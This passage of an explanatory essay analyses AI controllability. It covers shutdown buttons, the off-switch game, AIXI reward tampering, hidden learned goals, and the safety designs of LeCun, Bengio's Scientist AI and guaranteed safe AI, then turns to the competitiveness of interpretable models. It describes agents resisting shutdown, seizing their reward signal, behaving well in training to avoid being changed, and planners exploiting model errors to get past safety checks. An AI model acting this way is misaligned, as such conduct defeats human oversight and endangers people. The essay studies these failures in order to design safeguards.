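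Engineers could add a separate reward for maintaining the button, but they would have to decide how large to make it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. In 2015 they left the problem open, having found no utility function that met all their conditions. They used the button as a simplified model of correction in general and didn't expect anyone to install this exact mechanism.

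### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed this in 2017 with a model called the *off-switch game*. In the game, a robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

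Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and the person knows whether the plan is good, the person will allow it only if it is, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, which the exact payment did not provide.

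This reason to wait for a person's judgment gets weaker if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes more certain that its plan is good. If the person misjudges the plan more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot is sure that the plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never makes mistakes.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to agents that are unsure of their goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies people. The agent might find that drugs work best. Even if the programmers said they were unhappy with this, the agent would resist being switched off, because the drugs would produce more satisfaction in total. It may be unsure which drug works best, but it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. The programmers' specification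 error is now in the rule for learning the goal instead of in the goal itself.

### A reward that an agent can seize

In AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, a single equation defines the entire agent. Somewhat simplified, AIXI chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−L(q)) × R(q, plan),

where the sum covers every program q that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. L(q) is the length of the program in bits, and R(q, plan) is the total future reward that the program predicts if AIXI follows the plan. Shorter programs count for more, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. AIXI has no trained weights, and a mathematician can read the whole design in a few minutes. But nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computation.

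AIXI receives its reward as a number from outside. If people reward it by pressing a button, the number arrives through some physical device, and AIXI may be able to take control of that device. This is called *reward tampering*. Suppose people press the button ten times a day, for one point each time. If AIXI controlled the signal, it could get a point every second, or 86,400 a day. Even a plan with a 1% chance of success would yield 864 points a day on average, so AIXI could easily choose tampering over doing the work while following its equation exactly as written.

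Omohundro discusses a similar problem for the chess robot, which might keep its number of wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, the easiest way is to change the register without playing. That wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games, and such a robot would have a reason to protect its measurements from tampering. So reward tampering doesn't depend on training, but designers can reduce it by defining the goal in terms of the world instead of a signal.

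### A goal that loses its meaning

A goal about the world has to use the terms of some model of the world, and a better model may not contain those terms. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model. In the 18th century, many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose engineers of that time had told a machine to keep as much caloric as possible in a water tank. If the machine later learned modern physics, its new model would contain no such fluid.

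The machine would need to replace caloric with another concept, such as energy or entropy, a quantity that rises when heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Mixing hot and cold water in an insulated tank leaves the energy unchanged but raises the entropy. The machine would therefore have no reason to mix the water if it chose energy, but would start at once if it chose entropy. Even if the engineers read every word of the original goal, they couldn't tell which it would do.

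De Blanc suggested translating an agent's goal from its old model of the world to a new one by matching each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it. This helps only if there are good matches. Bostrom says that needing such a translation is one reason an agent might change how it represents its goals, although he expects agents generally to protect their goals.

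An ontological crisis requires an agent to learn about the world, but not to learn what to value. Engineers could avoid the crisis by preventing the hospital robot from ever updating its model of the world, but the robot would then keep using the same floor plan after the hospital had moved its wards. That may be acceptable in a narrow job where little changes, but a more general agent would have to update its model.

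### The problem that a written goal removes

The main alignment problem that does depend on training is a *hidden learned goal*, a goal that a system acquires through training and that differs from the one its makers trained for. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed the most worrying case, a network that has itself become an optimiser, meaning it searches among possible actions for those that best serve a goal represented inside it. Training selects the network for good behaviour on the training examples, and several different goals may produce that behaviour.

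Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. If the training levels have two keys and ten chests, an agent that tries to collect keys does about as well as one that collects them only to open chests. In a level with ten keys and two chests, the trained agent went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. With a hand-written agent, engineers could give a point for each chest opened and none for keys. The agent would still pick up keys when it needed them, but it would have no separate goal of collecting them.

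Hubinger and colleagues also warned that an advanced network with a different goal might behave well during training so that its makers wouldn't change it, and pursue its own goal later. Soares and colleagues described the same possibility for an agent whose programmers have written the wrong goal. But if the goal is in the code, the agent can't hide it from programmers who read it there. The agent could still hide its plans, unless the programmers can also inspect its search.

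This advantage disappears if one of the agent's parts is a powerful learned optimiser. A network that detects whether a person is in the hospital robot's corridor may be wrong, but it has no influence over anything else. Suppose the engineers replace the search program with a network that proposes three complete plans, and the written formula only picks the best one. If all three plans disable the security cameras, the formula can only pick a plan that disables them. People can still read the formula as easily as before, but they can no longer work out from it what the robot is trying to do.

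### Would people do better with a learned goal?

The case for a written goal is that it makes the remaining problems easier to study. Bostrom notes that if designers can reliably give an agent a particular goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal before anyone builds the agent. The engineers in the shutdown example could calculate that a shutdown reward of 8 points was too low because the formula gave 10 points for the task. Nobody can look up the corresponding number in a language model. So far, though, this kind of analysis has been better at showing why a design fails than at finding one that works.

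A more practical objection is that it may be impossible to write a capable agent by hand. Writing the formula is the easy part of building the hospital robot. The robot also has to recognise a patient from camera images and predict where she will walk, and nobody can write good rules for that. Deep Blue did well with largely hand-written parts, but only at chess. AIXI needs no hand-written knowledge, but no computer can run it. In practice, a capable agent with a written goal would almost certainly have learned parts.

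The strongest argument against writing the goal is that training may give a system values that nobody could write down. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Thorstad argues that language models change this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying the aim was to save lives, not to create unnecessary harm. Thorstad accepts that a goal could go dramatically wrong if engineers had to hard-code it as a simple instruction. In his view, returning to written goals could bring back a problem that training has partly solved.

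GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction, but weak evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories and a deadline. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent can know what its makers intended without having any reason to do it. The agents that reached outside systems in 2026 ran on much more capable models than GPT-4o, so a better grasp of what people mean evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour. People also can't read a learned goal as they could a written one, because nobody can inspect the model to check which values it absorbed.

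How much this matters depends on the job. A delivery robot can harm people in a limited number of ways, and engineers could probably list most of them, test the formula and correct it after near misses. An agent that runs a company or a research programme could do harm in more ways than anyone could list, and its first serious mistake might do too much damage for people to correct the formula afterwards. A readable formula that leaves out most of what people care about would be a poor safeguard for an agent like that.

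## Do designed objectives around learned models make agents controllable?

Nobody can write good rules for recognising a child, so even an agent with a written goal needs learned parts. Three groups of researchers try to keep such agents under control by specifying only what they pursue or what they may do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants people to write a fixed cost function for the agent to minimise. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, wants a system with no goals of its own to veto risky actions. David Dalrymple and his colleagues want a proof that the chance of harm is below a set limit. All three designs still depend on a neural network being right about facts such as whether a child is in front of a hospital robot.

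### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun set out his design in a position paper (2022) and called it *objective-driven AI* in slides (2023). The agent predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that cause it the least "discomfort", a number that a cost module computes. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including the cost module, which the table splits into its two parts, following lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024).

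| Part | Job | Designed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Learned |
| World model | Predicts the states that actions would lead to | Learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores discomfort by a formula that training can't change | Designed |
| Critic | Predicts future values of the intrinsic cost | Learned |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest total cost | Designed |
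| Short-term memory | Stores past states and their costs | Learned |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for each task | Learned |

The last column follows *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, which describes every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost as a trained neural network.

Suppose engineers set the robot's penalty at 1 point per minute plus 1,000 points times the chance of hitting someone. The robot can drive past a child in the corridor, which takes 4 minutes, or use the lift, which takes 7. If the world model predicts a 2% chance of a collision in the corridor, that route's penalty is 4 + 20 = 24 points, against 7 for the lift, so the robot takes the lift. If the world model wrongly predicts 0.1%, the same formula gives the corridor a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5 points, and the robot drives past the child.

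Retraining can also change what the intrinsic cost measures, even if its formula stays the same. The formula uses perception's output, so a number that represented the distance to the nearest person may represent something else after training. The configurator, which is also learned, sets up the cost module for each task. The agent also doesn't always compare the costs of different plans before acting. In the "Mode-1" cycle on slides by LeCun (2022), a policy module picks an action directly from the perceived state.

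### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner makes errors in its world model more dangerous, because it looks for plans with a low predicted cost, and a wrong prediction can make that cost low. Suppose the robot considers many ways of driving past the child, with slightly different speeds and paths. Each really has a 2% chance of a collision and should have a cost of 24 points. The world model gets this right for 999 plans in 1,000. For the other one, it loses track of the child behind a trolley, predicts no risk and gives the plan a cost of 4.

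If the robot compares ten such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one has this error is about 1%. If it compares 10,000, the chance is above 99.99%. A faulty plan also scores higher than the lift, so the robot chooses it. A world model that is right about 99.9% of plans can therefore be wrong nearly every time about the plan the robot carries out.

LeCun's design could make such errors easier for the planner to find. Meta AI says every module should be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in one module's input would change a later result. A planner can use these calculations to adjust its actions, much as gradient descent adjusts weights. If turning slightly left lowers the predicted cost, the planner turns left, whether the turn protects the child or merely hides her from the model. It can exploit mistakes in the learned critic and gaps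 in a hand-written cost formula in the same way.

A common remedy is to train several world models, say five, and judge each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. A faulty plan then gets through only if all five make the same mistake. That would almost never happen if their errors were independent, but models trained on the same recordings tend to share gaps. If no recording shows a child running out from behind a trolley, all five may fail to predict the danger, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the plan is safe.

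### When does a world model learn the right variables?

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that one training method recovers the variables describing the real state of the world, such as positions and angles, if those variables follow a bell curve and change over time in a particular way. The model may store these variables as mixtures. For example, one of its numbers might be 0.6 times the child's position plus 0.8 times the robot's, and another 0.6 times the robot's position minus 0.8 times the child's. This is a rotation of the original variables, so it loses no information.

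Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning with the learned variables can give the same actions as planning with the true ones. But *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) restates the theorem with the condition that the cost must stay the same under every rotation. Such a cost can depend on how far the variables are from zero overall, but not on the child's position, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rule about keeping away from children. Engineers could use labelled examples to find the mixture that encodes the child's position, but the rule would then depend on their identifying it correctly.

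The experiments also suggest that robots may collect the wrong data. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a test with a simulated two-jointed arm. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. A delivery robot learning from its ordinary trips would collect similarly narrow data. The article also reports that a stress test by the same group found current models brittle.

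LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", but LeCun has given no definite date for its first world model. Engineers can adjust a written goal, such as a robot's penalty for collisions, but whether the robot avoids collisions also depends on its learned parts.

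### A predictor with a veto

LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026). Bengio has signed open letters warning about that risk. In 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to build what he calls *Scientist AI*, which would estimate the probability that statements are true without trying to bring about any outcome.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines learned models with parts designed by people. A *contextualization* step prepares the training data by separating facts from claims. If a porter writes that the corridor is always empty after six, the data record that the porter wrote this, not that it is true. A learned Predictor then estimates how likely the claim is to be true, helped by a learned Explainer that suggests possible reasons. People write the surrounding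 code, define which events count as harm and set the rule for the veto.

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with almost any goal would find survival and power useful. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training a Predictor with no goal that survival or power would help it achieve. Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Otherwise it might learn to make its predictions come true, for instance by forecasting a bread shortage that leads people to buy up the bread.

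The veto rule compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it doesn't. If these probabilities are p and q, it blocks the action when

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) ≥ α,

where people choose α. The 2026 paper states this rule for releasing an answer, but an engineer could apply it to the robot. Suppose α is 1 and the risk while the robot waits is 0.1%. The Predictor thinks the shape ahead is probably a coat stand but gives a 10% chance that it is a child. Driving on carries a 0.1% risk of hitting someone if it is a coat stand and 19% if it is a child. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 2%. The difference in the formula is then about 3, so the system blocks the move. A planner that relied only on the likeliest explanation would have used 0.1% and driven on.

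This is Bengio and colleagues' main reply to the problem of uncertainty. An honest Predictor keeps dangerous possibilities in its estimate, and engineers can set a lower α to allow for errors. However, if the Predictor assigned only a 0.3% chance that the shape was a child, the estimated risk would be about 0.16% and the difference about 0.45. The system would allow the move, and the written rule would have worked as intended.

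Small risks can also add up. Ten approved actions that each raise the left-hand side by 0.9 would together multiply the odds of harm by about 8,100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that engineers need a separate check on the whole series of actions, and that the rule needs a safe default. Waiting is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not if the robot is blocking a stretcher.

### What does the Scientist AI theorem cover?

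Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups untrained Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

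In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any particular mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes could easily share a cause. A Predictor that wrongly classed flattery as harmless might misjudge every message for that one reason. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

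The theorem also doesn't cover the robot's most likely accident, in which a single wrong estimate injures the child, because Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude isolated honest mistakes. They also measure danger against the best estimate that the data and the Predictor's starting assumptions support. If the data and assumptions leave out children running from behind trolleys, even a perfect Predictor could approve a dangerous move.

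Search becomes a problem again when the Predictor guards another agent, because an agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, says more research is needed to determine whether vetoing plans this way would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. It suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on the agent's own design. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

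So far the case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the contextualization step but don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theorem's assumptions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million in new government funding, which gives the organisation much more money for this work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development.

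### A proof about the robot and the child

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier designed by people. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the agent meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The agent itself can be a network that people can't read.

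They think testing alone can't give enough confidence, because OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. But the load on a bridge is much easier to model than a child's behaviour.

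They propose modelling what a person might do, without predicting what the person will do. Suppose engineers assume only that a child runs at no more than 3 m/s, in any direction. The robot travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres to stop, and in that time the child could run 2.1 metres. If the robot starts braking with at least 2.55 metres between them, it will stop before they touch. At 0.2 m/s it needs a gap of only 0.95 metres. So in a corridor that leaves one metre between them, the robot can pass the child at 0.2 m/s, but not at its normal 1 m/s. This planning is conservative because the proof covers any movement the child could make within the assumed speed limit.

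A safety rule about children depends on the system detecting the child. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want. At level 4, people write the rule in formal logic, but learned networks link words such as "child" to what the sensors detect. If the network mistakes a child for a coat stand, the system won't apply the rule to her. They also rank world models, from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read. At level 3, AI may have helped to write the model, but experts audit every part of it.

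Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can account for the model's uncertainty. In their simplest example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and would need an ε of about one in a million for a 99.9% guarantee over those steps. ε also has to hold for the steps the robot chooses. Engineers who measured it on typical trips could badly underestimate it if the planner favored steps where the model is wrong.

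They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, people should be able to build an accurate enough world model too. That conclusion seems hasty, because the AI's knowledge may be stored in weights nobody can interpret. That knowledge may also be accurate about delivering medicines but not about what injures a child. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets people inspect them.

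### What happened to Safeguarded AI?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test this approach with its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. At the time, ARIA said the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field.

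Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and he has become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the programme and moved the money to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and to timely international agreement to use gatekeepers becoming less likely. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

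These changes postpone the test that matters most for the robot, but they don't show that guaranteed safe AI can't work. Software is easier to start with because engineers can describe a program much more completely than a hospital corridor. Earlier work on software is also encouraging. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks in tests on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Some of ARIA's first-round physical projects are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet provide a measured limit on harm.

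Ammann's plan also includes a design that would suit the hospital robot, in which a monitor checks the main controller and a simpler backup takes over when necessary. A learned planner could choose the route while a short written program checked the robot's distance from the child and braked in time. Engineers wouldn't need to prove anything about the planner, although they would still need a reliable detector. The monitor could also check the proof's assumptions against what happens, and raise an alarm if it measured a child running at 4 m/s when the model allowed only 3. However, the robot might already be too close to the child to stop in time.

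## Can designed or hybrid systems compete?

A manufacturer that adds a safety monitor to its delivery robot has to pay for the engineering, and the robot will sometimes wait for a child when a rival's would drive on. A hospital that compares delivery times may buy the rival's robot instead. The *competitiveness objection* to designed and hybrid systems is that if controllable systems cost more or do less, developers and users will choose others, and the safety methods won't protect people because they won't be used.

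The objection assumes such a gap exists, and that buyers care more about cost and performance than about control. Rudin accepts part of it. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* (2023), she says interpretable models are much harder to train, because people have to think through the reasoning and make sure it is right. She doesn't think this is really worth the effort for advertising. But ChatGPT convinced her that even low-stakes uses seem to need interpretability, because uninterpretable language models are harder to control and so more likely to help spread dangerous misinformation.

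Some buyers also want more than accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that a black box can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. It cites interviews in which some users thought a program for pathologists only had to highlight suspicious areas, and so didn't have to be very accurate. If enough doctors prefer systems they can understand, developers have a commercial reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice.

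### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version of the objection on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" If 1,000 patients needed the operation, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures. He also doesn't think people are much easier to interpret than neural networks. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes how he uses a handwritten number to show that people and networks can both recognise something without being able to say how.

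The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the lost accuracy.

Rudin argues that this kind of dilemma is usually false, because an accurate system doesn't have to be a black box. She wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that required one, despite having worked on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. That is a good answer for loans, where readable models come close to boosted trees in accuracy. It is less convincing for surgery, which depends heavily on images, and her own group's readable mammogram model lost some accuracy. Neither kind of AI surgeon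 exists, so nobody knows how much their cure rates would differ.

Hinton's question also leaves out who the patient is. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the 10% who aren't cured. If the training data contained too many white men, the AI surgeon might do worse for Black people and women. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops this reply by asking how far the AI surgeon's failures overlap with the human's. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients have typical tumours and 200 have unusual ones, and the two surgeons get these results:

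| Patients | Cured by AI surgeon | Cured by human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 800 typical | 784 | 640 |
| 200 unusual | 116 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

If the hospital sends the typical cases to the AI and the unusual ones to the human, it cures 784 + 160 = 944 patients, more than either surgeon alone. This is a good argument against choosing by averages, but not for readable models, because the hospital needs only records of who was cured, and it can collect those for a black box too.

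The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates prefers a human surgeon with help from AI. In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, he concludes that the AI surgeon should probably be legal, but with strict rules on training data and warnings about which patients it doesn't suit, like those on medicines. He also notes that AI surgeons need excellent human surgeons to learn from, and always picking the better surgeon for each case would deprive humans of practice on the ordinary cases where the AI does better.

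### How many errors do users have to catch?

A less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a black box makes 80 errors and an interpretable model makes 100. If users catch b of the black box's errors and r of the interpretable model's, the interpretable model comes out ahead only if

100 − r < 80 − b, which means r > b + 20.

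If an interpretable model makes 100 errors and a black box makes 80, the interpretable model leaves fewer errors uncaught only if its users catch more than 20 additional errors. If users of the black box catch 40 errors (50%), users of the interpretable model must catch more than 60 (60%). If users of the black box catch none, users of the interpretable model must catch more than 20.

Users can also overrule correct decisions. If they overrule 1% of the black box's 920 correct decisions, they add about 9 errors. If a readable model leads them to overrule 2% of its 900 correct decisions, they add 18. Users of the readable model would then have to catch at least 29 more errors than users of the black box, instead of 21.

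They might not, because in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Doctors may do better. Hatherley and colleagues are right that patients' health depends on how doctors respond to a system as well as on its accuracy, which is a reason to measure the errors that remain after doctors have used each system rather than assume that the readable one leaves fewer. The black box could also come with explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that these can make doctors and AI more accurate together, and any errors the explanations help doctors catch would raise b.

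Readable models have a better chance of competing if people find their faults before putting them to use. In Rudin's manhole project, the engineers objected to a model that relied on the number of neutral cables, and the team found a flaw in the database. Correcting such a flaw can prevent errors in later decisions, so users don't have to catch them one by one. If the bank's loan officers found a fault that caused 25 of the readable model's 100 errors, the corrected model would make 75 without extra help from its users.

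### Higher stakes and wider gaps

Suppose the readable model costs $50,000 more to develop but leaves 10 fewer errors per 1,000 decisions because its users catch more of them. An advertiser that loses $1 per error would need five million decisions to recover the extra cost, while a bank that loses $5,000 per error would need only 1,000 loan decisions. This supports Rudin's view that high stakes justify the extra work.

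But high stakes also make uncaught errors more harmful. If users of the readable model catch only 10 more errors, 10 more remain, and the bank loses another $50,000 per 1,000 loans. In cancer care, such errors could kill patients, as London points out. High stakes therefore favour whichever system leaves fewer serious errors, and that won't always be the readable one.

Counting all errors equally can also hide the most costly ones. Suppose a black box makes 80 ordinary errors and a designed system makes 100, at $1,000 each. The black box also has a 1% chance of making a $10 million error, which a proven limit rules out in the designed system. The black box's expected cost is $80,000 + $100,000 = $180,000, compared with $100,000 for the designed system. The guarantee is then worth more than the black box's 20 extra correct decisions, even if users catch none of the errors.

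The more accurate the black box is, the more errors the interpretable model's users must catch to match it. The table shows how many of the model's 100 errors they must catch as the black box improves.

| Black box's errors | If its users catch none | If its users catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | more than 10 | more than 55 |
| 80 | more than 20 | more than 60 |
| 50 | more than 50 | more than 75 |
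| 20 | more than 80 | more than 90 |

With a gap as large as in the last row, it is hard to believe that reading the model would make up the difference.

For some tasks, such as writing software or holding a conversation, nobody can yet build an interpretable model that performs as well as the leading language models. The options are then to use a black box, leave the work to people, or go without. Rudin accepts black boxes when a person can correct the output afterwards, and she gave AIhub the example of a program that outlines organs in medical images. A hybrid can compete where interpretable models cannot yet, because it keeps the capable network and puts checks around it. The checks require extra engineering, add some delay, and block some good actions by mistake.

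### Who profits from a black box?

A readable model may fail in the market even when it is as accurate as a black box. Anyone who has seen the three CORELS rules can copy them, so a company can't easily charge a court for each use. Rudin argues that companies that sell individual predictions could lose their profits to such a model. She told AIhub that interpretable models are "harder to sell" and that some sellers will always use black boxes to hide their technology.

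Rudin also sees a conflict of responsibility. If a typing error in a complicated risk score keeps someone in prison, the prisoner may suffer for years while the company that sold the score loses nothing. In another of her examples, Google used BreezoMeter's secret model during the California wildfires of 2018, and the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. According to Rudin, a free index from the US Environmental Protection Agency would have been reliable, and outsiders will never learn what went wrong with BreezoMeter's model.

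Sellers reply that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that with a well-designed score, people can only get a better result by improving what the score measures. That is a good aim, but existing scores don't always achieve it. Borrowers have raised their FICO scores without becoming more likely to repay.

Her stronger proposal is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. Selling a black box in such cases could count as false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could receive a single payment and release their work to the public, which she thinks would appeal to universities and charities. She admits that if the rule applied too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could help. Her weaker proposal would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how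 accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger rule would not apply to the black box with 80 errors, because the interpretable model makes 100. But if users of the interpretable model caught 30 more errors than users of the black box, fewer errors would remain, so a better rule would compare the decisions people make with each model. Companies would also have little reason to look hard for a good rival to their own product. They could quickly train a poor decision tree and report its accuracy. Letting outsiders train models on the same data would make this harder, although medical and criminal records are difficult to share.

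Checkable systems already have an advantage when the buyer bears the consequences of mistakes. Google, which runs its own data centres, chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule partly because it was readable. Mobileye promotes its written safety rules, presumably because carmakers and regulators can inspect them. Neither case shows how much performance a buyer would give up for a system it can check.

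### What the law requires

European law calls for transparency and explanations, but its main provisions on them don't favor interpretable models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions. Rudin notes that the rules on explaining such decisions don't require an interpretable model, and that it isn't clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) adds that scholars doubt how well this right works in practice when models are complex.

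The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess credit. Article 13 (European Commission) requires their operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and their instructions to state the system's accuracy. This covers about half of Rudin's weaker proposal, since the provider doesn't have to report how well an interpretable model would have done. Article 86 (text from Mishcon de Reya) lets people affected by certain decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role. A bank could probably satisfy both articles with a neural network, good instructions and a post-hoc explanation.

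The EU has also postponed many of the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for systems used in credit, employment, education and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators rushed the change through so it would take effect before the original deadline. A bank that has already paid to comply must compete for another 16 months with banks that haven't.

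An approval procedure can favour readable models without mentioning them. Insurers often have to file their pricing models with regulators, which is one reason actuaries still use fairly simple formulas. Insurers accept the limits of those formulas because their competitors need approval too.

### Would a slower frontier help?

Another reply to the objection draws on calls in 2026 to limit how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems. If every leading company had to slow down, a company could spend a year on proofs or readable parts without losing customers to a faster rival.

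Hinton doubted in 2023 that companies would do this. According to MIT Sloan, he said that stopping AI development might be rational, but that the idea was naive and unlikely to happen, partly because companies and countries compete. By then, more than 27,000 people had signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The disagreement continued in September 2026, when researchers and lawmakers were calling for stronger safeguards while President Trump said that the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He was applying the competitiveness objection to countries. A limit on American companies alone would not answer it, and ARIA changed its plans partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

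Even a pause that everyone observed would help some methods more than others. OpenAI's sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. If the price of computation halved every two years, a sparse network would cost what an ordinary one costs today after about 13 years at the low end of that range and about 20 years at the high end. Better training methods could shorten this, but a six-month pause would make little difference. It could help much more with a monitor or a permission system, which engineers can add to existing networks. A slowdown would also have to exempt work on all these methods, because slowing all research equally would leave the gap unchanged.

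The race with China is also irrelevant to many of the decisions Rudin writes about. A court that scores defendants with three public rules isn't competing with courts in another country. A government could also require readable bail scores without slowing any company's work on language models.
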